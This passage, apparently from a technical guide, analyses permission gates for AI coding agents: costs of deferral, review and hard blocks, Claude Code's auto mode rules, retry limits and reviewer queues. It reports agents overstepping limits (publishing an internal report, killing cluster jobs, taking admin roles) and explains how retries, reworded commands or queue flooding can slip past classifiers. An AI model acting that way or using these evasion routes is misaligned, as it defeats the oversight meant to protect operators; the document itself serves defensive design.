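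The order of the models matters too. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) used three tiers of models, based on nurses, physicians and specialists, to assess medical cases. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, and putting more advanced models in the early tiers improved performance by more than 2%. This makes sense for checks run in sequence, because later tiers may never see a danger that the early ones miss. The system also often flagged cases for a clinician when its models were over 90% confident, mainly because they rated the risk as high or critical. An agent's gate could likewise escalate because of the possible loss as well as the uncertainty.

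As of late 2026, the main argument for cascades is lower cost, because they let an operator use a slow model for only a small share of actions. They are less reliable for improving on the decisions that the best available model would make alone.

### Handing the step to a more trusted model

Unlike a second look, deferral has the gate discard the agent's proposal, so a flaw hidden in it no longer matters. Researchers who study control protocols usually assume that the trusted model is less capable than the agent.

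"Trusted" here means the operator has good reason to think the model won't cause harm deliberately. A trusted model can still misunderstand a request or break something by accident. A weaker model may also fail at the step, leave work that doesn't fit the agent's plan, or need time to read the whole session before it can act.

There seems to be no published measurement of these losses for agents, but the calculation is straightforward. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, allow the cost of giving a case to an expert to include both the cost of a wrong answer and a fixed charge for asking. For an agent's step, the expected cost of deferral is

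*k* + *qW* + *psL*

where *k* is the cost of the computation, *q* is the added chance that the step fails, and *W* is the cost of redoing it. As before, *p* is the chance that the agent's action is harmful and *L* is the resulting loss. The new term *s* is the share of the agent's harmful actions that the trusted model would repeat.

A review costs *c* + *pmL*, where *m* is the reviewer's miss rate, so *s* has the same role for deferral as *m* has for review. Deferral is cheaper than review when

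*k* + *qW* + *psL* < *c* + *pmL*.

Suppose the computation costs $0.10, the trusted model fails one more step in ten, and redoing a failed step costs $20. Deferral then costs $2.10 plus any repeated harm. As before, the loss is $10,000, a wrong block costs $50 and a review costs $5.

| Harmful actions repeated | With a reviewer who misses 20% | With a reviewer who misses 86.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Defer from 0.02% to 8.7%; never review | Defer from 0.02% to 8.7%; never review |
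| 50% | Defer from 0.04% to 0.10%; review from 0.10% to 2.2% | Defer from 0.04% to 0.95%; never review |

The percentages are values of *p*. The gate should allow the action if *p* is below the range given and block it if *p* is above. For the 1,009 flags in the worked example, deferral would cost about $6,600 a day if the trusted model repeated 5% of the harm and $47,000 if it repeated half. Careful review would cost $23,000.

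The trusted model's independence from the agent therefore matters more than its price. The trusted model will probably avoid most slips, but it may well repeat a misunderstanding if the user's request was vague, and it may follow a planted instruction if it reads the same document. The gate can reduce the second risk by showing the model the user's request without the suspicious material. An earlier version of the agent may share too many of the agent's habits to be a good choice.

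The calculation also assumes that the trusted model adds no harm. One new harmful mistake in 2,000 steps would add an average of $5 to the cost of each step, as much as a review. Deferral is therefore most attractive for short, ordinary steps that a weaker model does well, such as deleting build output, and much less so for a database migration.

### When to run a check before asking a person

Suppose a gate is about to send an action to a person. It could first run a check that costs *k*, let the action run if the check clears it, and ask the person only if the check flags it. The check saves a review each time it clears an action. It also lets some harmful actions through that the person would have caught. Running it first is worthwhile if

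*k* < (share cleared) × *c* − *p* × *m*₁ × (1 − *m*) × *L*

where *m*₁ is the check's miss rate and *m* is the reviewer's miss rate on the actions that the check clears.

Anthropic's slow check drops 11% of true catches and keeps 5% of false alarms. In the worked example, about 0.11% of the quick check's flags would be harmful. With the careful reviewer, a slow check like Anthropic's would save about $4.76 in review time per flag and add about $0.97 in expected harm, so it would be worth up to about $3.80 per flag. A multi-agent system for sorting security alerts cost about 11 cents per alert, so an operator could easily afford such a check.

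If 0.9% of the flagged actions are harmful, the saving is about the same, but the added harm rises to about $7.90. The careful reviewer should then see those actions directly, even if the check is free. With these costs, skipping the check becomes the better choice when about 0.5% of the flagged actions are harmful. A cheap check is most useful for filtering a large number of mildly suspicious actions.

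The check is worth more if the reviewer is inattentive. If the reviewer would catch only 13.6% of the harmful actions, little is lost when they don't see them, so the check is worth up to about $3.40 even at 0.9%. The same is true if the reviewer and the model tend to miss the same harmful actions. For example, the testers approved nearly all of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier allowed.

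An accurate enough check can also replace the human reviewer. If the gate blocked every action the slow check flagged among the 1,009, it would wrongly block about 47 and miss one harmful action, at a total cost of about $12,000 a day. That is roughly half the cost of careful review, because the check misses 11% of harmful actions, compared with 20% for the reviewer. This comparison assumes that Anthropic's error rates would hold for another company's flags. The results on ambiguous tasks are a good reason to measure those rates before replacing the reviewer.

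## Hard blocks, retries and stopping a session

A gate that weighs trade-offs needs an estimate of how likely each action is to cause harm. For a few kinds of action, no available estimate is precise enough to justify going ahead, so the gate can use its strictest response, a hard block.

### Which actions to refuse outright

In August 2026, Anthropic described three actions by agents inside the company that Claude Code's auto mode had stopped. In one case, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across a large computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

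Each case illustrates a reason for a hard block. Nobody can take back a report that strangers have copied, so the loss may be permanent. Deleting jobs on a shared cluster can harm people other than the user, and the user can't consent for them. An agent with full administrative control might be able to switch off logging or change the gate's rules, so the possible loss includes any harm the gate would have prevented later.

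Suppose a wrong block costs $50 and a harmful action could cost $10 million. Without a reviewer, the gate should block the action if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 200,000. An operator would need about 600,000 examples with no harmful ones to show that a kind of action is safer than that.

A hard block also has to be narrow. In the worked example, refusing all of the company's roughly 800 irreversible actions a day would cost up to $40,000 a day, mostly from blocking ordinary actions such as emails to customers. A better rule blocks only a kind of action that is rarely harmless, such as sending passwords to an outside server, or one that a person can easily do by hand.

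A threshold lets any action through if its score is low enough. A hard block on a kind of action, such as sending out passwords, applies whatever the score, so a plausible reason for the action makes no difference. It also stops the occasional harmless case.

### The ladder in Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode uses both approaches. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the gate takes the first of these steps that applies:

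1. It follows the user's own rules, which can allow, deny or require a prompt for particular commands. It suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that covers every Python command.
2. It allows tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

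Some files inside the project are exceptions. Edits to the version history or the agent's own settings go to the classifier even if the user has written a rule allowing them.

The documentation lists more than 40 kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default, though the user can still authorise most of them by name. The sixty deletions would be among the blocked actions because the files existed before the session.

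The only unconditional default rule is that the classifier must never approve data exfiltration, which means sending private data or code somewhere external. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An administrator can set a stricter block by adding a "deny" rule to the organisation's central settings. This rule takes effect before the action reaches the classifier, and according to Anthropic, nobody can override it.

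Even the unconditional rule depends on the classifier recognising a leak, and in Anthropic's tests the classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic leaks. Some leaks can therefore get through, even though the "never approved" rule has no exceptions.

The gate is also protected against tampering. It ignores classifier rules stored in the project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own exceptions. It blocks the agent from typing into its own control interface or altering the record of the session. But the user can lift the default rule against bypassing auto mode, which makes sense if the main worry is honest mistakes. An operator worried about planted instructions or the agent's own aims should probably make that rule unconditional.

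The gate handles deletion of the user's home directory or the root of the file system separately. In a terminal, it asks the user and refuses if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. This is much safer for an unattended session than running the command after a delay unless someone objects.

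### Why a refusal should not end the session

After a refusal, the agent learns why and may try something safer. Anthropic tells its agent not to look for a way around the block, and in most sessions it now gives only the name of the rule as the reason, such as "Data Exfiltration". OpenAI gives Codex a fuller explanation and tells it to find a substantially safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

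Without this second chance, false alarms would ruin many long sessions. If the false alarm rate is *f* and the gate checks *n* harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At the 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks that Anthropic measured, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one. If every block ended the session, more than half of these sessions would be stopped by mistake. If the agent can continue, it usually needs only one retry after a wrongful block.

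The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but they probably cluster. If the gate misclassifies a company server as external, it may block every attempt to use that server. Wrongful blocks would then be concentrated in fewer sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, whether right or wrong. With independent false alarms at 0.4%, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a session would reach 10% after only 26 checked actions. Gusto's sessions may be short, or its false alarms may cluster.

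In the data from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex found another way to proceed after more than half of refusals. The rest still took up someone's time, so a refusal has a downside even when it doesn't end the session.

Agents can do much worse when they don't know why something failed. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks under increasingly strict limits. The strictest level allowed only listed network connections, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents saw these limits only as ordinary error messages.

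All 12 agents' success rates fell under the strictest limits, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Some agents retried blocked actions, some found another route, and some gave up. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution.

Only seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest limits. An agent that had previously solved all seven would have lost only 7.9 points on them, so most of the 18.3-point drop came from tasks that could still be solved. The true losses are slightly smaller, because the original tests rejected some valid solutions. Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether explaining the limits would have helped, but an agent that knows an approach is blocked at least has a reason to stop trying it.

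A gate can also block an action because its check failed. If Anthropic's classifier returns no usable verdict, the action does not run. OpenAI tells Codex that a timeout does not prove that the action is unsafe, which should keep Codex from abandoning a good plan.

### Why retries need a limit

A second chance for harmless actions is also a second chance for harmful ones. If each harmful attempt has an independent 17% chance of passing, which was the classifier's miss rate on real overeager actions, the chance that at least one passes grows quickly:

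| Harmful attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 20 | 98% |

Since the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, the figure for three attempts could be between 25% and 66%.

Real attempts are not independent either. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same command, the chance stays at 17% however often the agent repeats it. Stating the reason for a block helps an honest agent find a safer route, but an agent with its own aims could use that reason to make its next attempt look more acceptable. The chance could then rise faster than in the table.

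Claude Code limits retries by counting refusals. After three in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user about each action. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action, so the user has to read this prompt carefully, which people often fail to do with routine prompts.

OpenAI's Codex stops its current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A mechanism that stops a session after too many failures or refusals is sometimes called a circuit breaker.

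The two limits work differently in long sessions. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, Claude Code would reach twenty wrongful refusals after about 5,000 checked actions, so a very long run could pause although nothing was wrong. Codex counts only recent refusals, so it would almost certainly keep going. But if every tenth action were refused, Codex would never reach its limit of ten refusals in 50 reviews, while Claude Code would call a person after 200 checked actions. Even with a limit of twenty total refusals, a 17% miss rate would let about four harmful actions through, on average, before the twentieth refusal.

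If false alarms were independent, a session with 200 harmless actions would have about a 1 in 80,000 chance of three refusals in a row. But an agent that still needs the same unfamiliar server may well trigger another false alarm when it retries. If half of retries did so, about 18% of these sessions would reach three refusals in a row. Calling the user would still be useful in those sessions, even though nothing dangerous happened, because the user can tell the gate about the server.

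In March 2026, Anthropic's gate ended an unattended run once it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the refused action still does not run, but the agent now keeps working. This prevents false alarms from ending an overnight run, but it also removes the limit on retries when nobody is watching. Operators can have Claude Code pass each refusal to their own software, which could count refusals and end the run.

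### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%).

The sessions came from May and June 2026, and only from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session for severity, on the 0-to-10 scale described earlier, and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

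Users chose the mode themselves, so the comparison was not randomised. For example, an engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that they leave auto mode when working on production infrastructure so they can check each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 2.6% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents do more in each auto mode session, serious harm would occur in about 0.06% of all sessions in each mode. The published comparison omits the flagging rates and the number of sessions. A randomised trial would assign the mode by chance and grade a random sample of all sessions, including unflagged ones.

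Anthropic also commissioned the evaluation company Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit from the gate.

### Stricter rules closer to production

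A gate's rules can also depend on how much could be lost. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes the following rules for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Production is the system that serves real customers, and staging is a copy of it used for rehearsal.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Run | Run | Run |
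| Propose a change for a person to review | Run | Run | Run |
| Change something directly | Run | Run and notify | Ask for approval |
| Delete something | Ask for approval | Ask for approval | Refuse |

An approval expires, and it covers only the exact action and settings approved. An agent with permission to restart one program can't use that permission to restart another.

Narasimha's circuit breaker responds to failed repairs as well as refusals. An agent might keep restarting a shop's checkout program when the fault is in a database. Each restart looks reasonable, so a check that judges each action separately may allow them all. The breaker stops the agent if repeated repairs fail or a change doesn't help, then hands the incident to a person. The design is sensible, but Narasimha has not measured how much harm it prevents or how often it would interrupt useful work.

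Other designs add steps between continuing and shutting down. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM framework that can slow an agent's tool calls or isolate sensitive resources before resorting to permanent shutdown. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

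Amazon's Bedrock Agents can pause an agent for confirmation in two ways. With user confirmation, the user sees the proposed function and its settings and answers yes or no. With return of control, the agent passes the proposed call to the surrounding application, which can ask a person, run its own check, change the settings or reject the call.

AWS illustrates user confirmation and return of control with an agent that requests time off for employees. If the agent enters the wrong dates, user confirmation lets the employee refuse the request, while return of control also lets the application correct it. However, return of control applies to every action in a group, so a developer who groups harmless lookups with time-off requests will have to handle the lookups too. Neither mode is a hard block, because a person can approve the action.

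### The case for simple limits

A fixed limit doesn't need a calibrated score, and administrators can read and test it before any agent runs. It also works the same way on every attempt. If a rule blocks all connections to a particular server, an agent is no more likely to get through in twenty attempts than in one. If a classifier misses 17% of attempts, the chance that it misses at least one in twenty can reach 98%.

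*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested such a limit on a small scale. Coding agents worked on projects that tempted them to use forbidden parts of a mock online service, and a gate that used no model blocked those requests. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped all 11 forbidden requests. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 comparable runs.

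Dhuri also gave some agents a page of written rules. Two of the five attempts were by agents with the rules and three by agents without them, which is too few to show whether the rules helped. Because of a scripting error, no agent with the rules was tested on the online service without the gate. One agent's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it followed a line in the rules that conflicted with its tasks.

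Simon Willison prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access to auto mode's model-based protection, because the model may judge similar cases differently. Trębacz and colleagues also don't expect reviewing models to provide firm guarantees. Companies can combine fixed rules with a model's review. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro, for example, block recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it, and let the classifier judge the rest.

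A fixed rule works only to the extent that it matches the harm it is meant to prevent. A rule that requires a prompt for commands beginning with "git push" misses the same operation if the agent puts an option between the two words. Claude Code's check for deleting the home directory covers two deletion commands, but other commands can delete it too. The paired tasks from Wu and colleagues showed that the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, and a rule that checks only the command's text can't detect the difference.

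A limit is safer when the system that carries out the action enforces it. In Narasimha's design, Kubernetes rejects deletions from agents' accounts, even if an agent gets around the gate with a stolen credential. Such a limit can still be crude. Another rule in the design prevents an agent from reducing a service to zero running copies, but not from reducing it from fifty to one. For permanent deletion, though, a crude limit may be enough. PocketOS's cloud provider would have blocked the deletion of the production database if the agent's credentials had not permitted it.

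## Choosing what to review when reviewers are scarce

Hard blocks handle a few kinds of action without a person, but they leave many flags that someone should ideally check. In the worked example, sending all 1,009 flags to careful reviewers would cost about $23,000 a day, compared with $50,000 for blocking them all. But the company can review only 100 actions a day. If every flagged action had the same 0.9% chance of being harmful, it wouldn't matter which 100 the gate picked, and reviewing them would save only about $2,700 a day. In practice, some flags are worth far more of a reviewer's time than others.

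### The value of a review

It seems natural to review the riskiest actions first. But the gate can block a very risky action without anyone's help, so reviewing it adds little and can even make things worse. The value of review is the expected loss avoided by having a person review an action instead of taking the better of allowing and blocking it. In the notation of the earlier thresholds, and before the cost of the review itself, it is

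min(*pL*, (1 − *p*)*B*) − *pmL*

The first part is the expected loss without a reviewer, where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The second part is the expected loss from harmful actions that the reviewer misses. The table uses the same figures as before: a loss of $10,000, a wrong block that costs $50, and a careful reviewer who misses 20% of harmful actions.

| Chance of harm | Expected loss if allowed | If blocked | If reviewed | Value of review |
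|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | $50 | $2 | $8 |
| 0.5% | $50 | $50 | $10 | $40 |
| 2% | $200 | $49 | $40 | $9 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $45 | $200 | −$155 |

As before, a review helps most when the chance that an action is harmful is near 0.5%. At 0.1%, there is little loss to avoid. At 10%, the gate should block the action without review, because the harmful actions the reviewer would miss cause more loss than blocking the harmless ones.

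Suppose a day's flags fall into four groups: 50 with a 10% chance of harm, 100 with 2%, 200 with 0.5% and 650 with 0.1%. That makes about nine harmful actions in 1,000, roughly as in the worked example. The gate can pick its 100 reviews in several ways:

| How the gate picks 100 actions | What the reviews save per day |
|---|---|
| Highest risk first | −$7,300 |
| At random | $630 |
| Block the 10% group, then highest risk first | $900 |
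| Highest value first | $4,000 |

Reviewing the riskiest actions first is worse than picking at random. It spends half the budget on the 10% group, which contains about five harmful actions, and reviewers let one through. Automatically blocking the 10% group prevents that damage, but the budget then goes to the 2% group, where reviews save less than a quarter as much as they would in the 0.5% group.

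The ranking also depends on the stakes. An action with a 0.1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss has a review value of $30. An action with a 5% chance of a $100 loss has a review value of $4, which is less than the $5 the review costs.

A review can't be worth more than the cost of a wrong block, however large the possible loss, because blocking is always available. So the best candidates for review are doubtful actions that would be expensive to block. For an action with a 2% chance of harm, a review is worth $9 if a wrong block would cost $50, but $160 if it would delay a product release and cost $500.

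A review's value also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. In Wauters's game, miss rates ranged from 11.7% to 64.7%, depending on the command. At a 0.5% chance of harm, a review is worth $44 at the lowest miss rate and $17 at the highest. If reviewers also refuse harmless actions at a rate *f*, the gate should subtract (1 − *p*)*fB* from that value. Players refused to delete build output 45% of the time, and at that rate the reduction is $22.

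Reviews also differ in length. A person could check five simple commands in the 15 minutes it takes to study one complicated script. If reviewing the script is worth $40 and reviewing each command is worth $9, the five commands are the better use of the time. The gate should therefore rank actions by the value of reviewing them per minute.

### The price of a full budget

When the gate assigns reviews to the 1,000 flags in order of value, its 100 reviews run out halfway through the 0.5% group. Reviewing any other action would displace a review worth about $40. So a review costs about $40, only $5 of which is for the reviewer's time.

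The gate would produce the same kind of list if it had no explicit budget but counted each review as costing $40 and skipped any action whose review was worth less. The extra $35, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier and economists call a shadow price, is how much the company would gain from room for one more review.

The extra charge falls as the budget grows. 300 reviews a day would cover the 0.5% and 2% groups, and the next review would be worth only $8. This helps an operator decide when to hire. Going from 100 to 200 reviews a day would save another $4,000 a day for about $500 of reviewers' time, while going from 200 to 300 would save $900 for the same $500.

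A price also lets the gate decide on each action as it arrives, without waiting for the rest of the day's flags. The operator can estimate the price from last week's traffic by sorting each day's flags by value and noting the value of the 100th. The gate then uses this price in place of the $5 in the threshold formulas. A price of $20 narrows the range for review just as a $20 interruption did earlier, and as the price approaches $40, the range shrinks toward 0.5% from both sides.

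Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version of this rule for a set of people and AI models who should each handle a fixed share of the tasks. The best policy subtracts a shadow price from each candidate's expected performance on a task and assigns the task to the candidate with the highest result. With two candidates, the scarcer one should get the tasks on which its lead is largest. That lead can vary by subject. In their data, one language model answered 47% of multiple-choice questions correctly and another answered 32%, but the weaker model did better on college chemistry.

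They also describe a way to find the price while the system runs. Each candidate has a running tally that rises when it gets a task and falls slightly when a task goes elsewhere, and its price is proportional to the tally. For reviewers who can see one action in 1,000, each review would add almost 1 to the tally and each unreviewed action would subtract 0.001. If the gate sends too many requests, the price rises until the gate sends fewer.

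The method controls only the long-run share, so a busy hour can still overwhelm the reviewers. It also needs quick feedback to learn how accurate each candidate is, and a gate rarely gets that.

### Several reviewers with separate limits

Early research on deferring decisions to people mostly ignored their limited time. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that the methods of the time would send every case to one analyst if that analyst was better than everyone else at everything. They argued that such an analyst should get only the cases that colleagues are most likely to get wrong.

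Alves and colleagues built a system called DeCCaF to do this for bank fraud. An alert model flags suspicious applications to open an account. DeCCaF then distributes the alerts among nine analysts and an automatic classifier, each of whom can take a limited number from each batch. It works in three steps:

1. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent.
2. Another estimates the chance that each analyst would judge the application correctly. It learns from past cases that only one analyst has reviewed, so the bank doesn't have to pay all nine to look at the same application.
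3. A solver searches for the assignment of the whole batch with the best expected result, giving more weight to costlier errors, while keeping everyone within their limit.

The main alternative in the tests assigned alerts one at a time, giving each to the analyst who seemed most likely to be right, or to the next best if that analyst had no capacity left. This can use up the best analyst's time on cases that others could have handled.

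DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better than the main alternative in five of six scenarios, which varied the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two kinds of error. If an accepted fraud counts as 1, the cost per 100 alerts in one scenario was 4.0 with random assignment, 3.6 with the one-at-a-time method and 3.4 with DeCCaF.

In the sixth scenario, DeCCaF did no better than assigning alerts at random. The model of the analysts was poor there, and its estimates of who would be right ranked their decisions worse than chance. An operator with only a few hundred past decisions per reviewer may have the same problem, since DeCCaF had about 2,900 per analyst and did worse with fewer.

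The analysts were also simulated, and the researchers gave each analyst and the classifier roughly the same number of alerts. The results therefore show the benefit of matching cases to people, but not the benefit of deciding how many cases need a person.

A gate on agents could use this method for requests that can wait in a batch, such as proposed deletions that a team reviews every afternoon. The solver took no more than a minute on the fraud alerts. The method is less suitable for a command that a programmer is waiting on, because the gate would have to decide before later requests arrived.

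Alves and colleagues also warn that this kind of assignment distorts performance reviews. An expert who gets all the hardest cases will make more mistakes than before and may look worse than colleagues who get the easy ones. They suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases to allow a fair comparison.

### How queues form

A daily budget takes no account of when requests arrive. A reviewer who needs three minutes per request can handle 20 an hour, but requests come in bursts and some take longer than others. The simplest queue model assumes one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, review times that vary randomly around the average, and a first-come, first-served order. If a reviewer can handle *μ* requests an hour and *λ* arrive, the average time from a request to its decision is

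1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours.

An extra request also makes later ones wait. The total waiting it causes, including its own, is *μ* / (*μ* − *λ*)² hours.

| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision | Total waiting caused by one more request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| 19 | 1 hour | 20 hours |

In this model, a reviewer who gets 19 requests an hour is busy 95% of the time, and the average request takes an hour from arrival to decision. At 20 an hour or more, the queue keeps growing. If 100 requests arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, the average decision takes about eight minutes, but if they all arrive within five hours, the reviewer has no slack and delays build up.

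Waiting costs money when it leaves a task unfinished. If each hour of waiting costs $10, one more request adds about $8 to the total cost when 15 requests arrive each hour, and $50 when 18 do. That $50 is more than any review in the example can save.

The gate's thresholds should therefore change with the backlog. The next table adds the cost of an action's own wait to the $5 cost of review and shows which actions should still go to the careful reviewer.

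| Expected time to a decision | Cost of the review and the wait | Review pays when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $5.50 | 0.07% and 2.2% |
| 1 hour | $15 | 0.19% and 1.7% |
| 2 hours | $25 | 0.31% and 1.2% |
| 3 hours | $35 | 0.44% and 0.73% |
| 3.5 hours | $40 | Never |

As the backlog grows, the lower threshold rises and the upper one falls, so the gate allows and blocks more actions without review. When the backlog clears, the thresholds move apart again and reviewers see cases that the gate would otherwise have decided. The best policy would narrow the range between them even sooner than the table does, because each new request also delays the ones behind it.

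When reviewers are busy, the lower threshold rises and more actions go through unchecked. The risk is limited in the example because the gate never allows anything above about 0.5%, however long the queue, since blocking has a lower expected loss above that point. Even so, one agent that floods the queue with requests could reduce scrutiny of all the others and of its own later actions. A separate limit for each agent would prevent that.

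### Rules that respond to congestion

Content moderators have the same problem. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer. Platforms typically remove posts that score above one threshold, keep those below another, and send the rest to human reviewers.

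Lykouris and Weng give two reasons why fixed thresholds work badly. First, too many posts fall between the thresholds in busy periods, so reviews come too late, while in quiet periods reviewers could have checked posts just outside the thresholds. Second, an average can hide a lot of uncertainty. A category of posts may look mostly harmless but contain a few very harmful ones, and human review would help more there than in a category where every post is mildly objectionable.

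For each new post, the rule compares the loss that a review could avoid with the number of similar posts already waiting. The avoidable loss is the smaller of the expected harm from keeping the post and the expected harm from removing it, multiplied by the time for which people will view the post. The system sends the post to the queue only if this loss, suitably weighted, is at least as large as the number waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post from the queue that is longest after adjusting for how quickly people can review each kind of post.

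The rule is meant to limit the total harm from wrong decisions and late reviews. Lykouris and Weng tested it in a simulation with nine reviewers most of the time and two the rest of the time. Posts arrived faster than even nine could handle. The rule's loss stayed close to that of an ideal benchmark with the same number of reviewers. Several rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the expected number of posts and reviewers. This is a good reason to base a gate's decisions on the actual backlog rather than a staffing schedule.

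*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) studies a language model that can either answer a question or pass it to a queue of experts. The system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer, each expert review, and each question waiting in the queue. Under the best policy, the model asks an expert only if the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the full penalty for asking, which includes the extra congestion for later questions.

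The system starts with no estimate of how reliable the model's confidence is, so it has to learn this from the experts' answers while keeping the queue short. The tests covered nine combinations of a small language model and a set of maths or medical questions, with 100,000 questions each. Experts could handle about 35% of the questions.

Regret is the extra loss compared with a policy that knew from the start how accurate the model was at each level of confidence. On eight of the nine combinations, methods that ignored the queue had 24 to 450 times the regret of the better version of the new method. These ratios are so large partly because the new method's regret was tiny. Ignoring the queue led to a regret of about 0.02 to 0.24 per question, where a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, which is still a lot for a mistake that is easy to avoid. On the ninth combination, the model was right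 95% of the time, so the queue was almost always empty and ignoring it did little harm.

Much of the benefit seems to come from considering the queue at all. On the same eight combinations, a simpler rule that used a queue threshold and treated the model's confidence as accurate also had lower regret than the methods that ignored the queue. An operator could probably start with a rule that simple.

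Another simulation varied the experts' speed. With slow experts, Saketos and colleagues' system asked for help only when the model's chance of being right fell below a threshold that averaged about 27%, and 77% of the final answers were correct. When experts answered at once, the threshold was 87.5%, and 99% of the answers were correct. The average queue was shorter than one question at every speed because the system asked slow experts fewer questions.

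Both studies assume that reviewers are always right. If they were, the values of review in the first table would be $10, $50, $49 and $45, and reviewing an action with a 10% chance of harm would look almost as useful as reviewing one with a 0.5% chance. But when reviewers miss 20% of harmful actions, each review of an action with a 10% chance of harm loses $155. A gate can still compare the value of a review with the backlog, but it has to calculate that value using its own reviewers' miss rate.

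The studies also assume that the operator knows in advance how long people will view a post, or how much harm a wrong answer and an hour of waiting each cause. Saketos and colleagues show that the speed of review and the mix of questions are easier to learn as the system runs, because it observes them even when it doesn't ask an expert.

### When nobody can review an action in time

Some actions will warrant review when no reviewer is available soon enough. The gate then needs an overflow rule, and the right rule depends on the kind of loss at stake.

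| Overflow rule | Works well when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The loss would be permanent and the task can pause | Delay does damage, as in an outage |
| Block | Harm is fairly likely, or a person can easily do the step by hand | Much other work depends on the step |
| Run in a restricted form | A copy or a smaller scope would limit the loss | The action reveals information |
| Run and check later | The loss grows slowly and someone can undo it | The loss is immediate and permanent |

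The sixty deletions can wait until morning, because unused files do no harm on the disk, whereas a colleague's only draft may be impossible to recover once deleted. But the gate also needs a rule for what else stops in the meantime. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practice, notes that an agent that carries on may build on its proposed action before a refusal arrives, while stopping everything lets one doubtful case hold up unrelated work. A sensible compromise is to let the agent continue with tasks that don't depend on the deletion.

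An approval can also go stale. If a colleague edits one of the files overnight and the programmer approves the deletion at 9 a.m., the approval applies to a version of the file that no longer exists. Jarmak recommends specifying how the system will reject stale approvals. For file deletions, the gate could compare the files' current contents with those at the time of the request and require a new approval if anything has changed.

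Jarmak's group of agents collects decisions for a person to make in the morning. Each request must include the outcome at stake, a question the person can answer in one line, the options, a recommended choice, and the reason the system can't decide. This should shorten each review and let reviewers handle more requests, although Jarmak has not measured the effect. The recommendation might also encourage people to approve without thinking.

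Blocking is the better choice for any action the gate would have blocked if it had no reviewers, which in the example means anything above about 0.5%. The gate should tell the agent that the action was blocked because no reviewer was available, so that the agent can propose it again when the queue is shorter.

Restricting an action reduces the possible loss, as a backup does, often by enough to make a review unnecessary. The gate could move the sixty files to a holding folder for a month instead of deleting them, save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or apply a change to one server before the other forty-nine. Disclosure is harder to restrict, since sending an outsider only half of a customer list still exposes that half.

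Checking later works if the loss builds up gradually. If an agent starts an unneeded server at $2 an hour and a person notices 12 hours later, the mistake has cost $24 and takes a minute to fix. The harm from a social media post similarly grows with the number of people who see it, so the moderation system can leave a post up while it waits for review. But most of the damage from a leaked password can happen before anyone looks at the log. Jarmak likewise points out that a checkpoint after an irreversible step can only document what happened.

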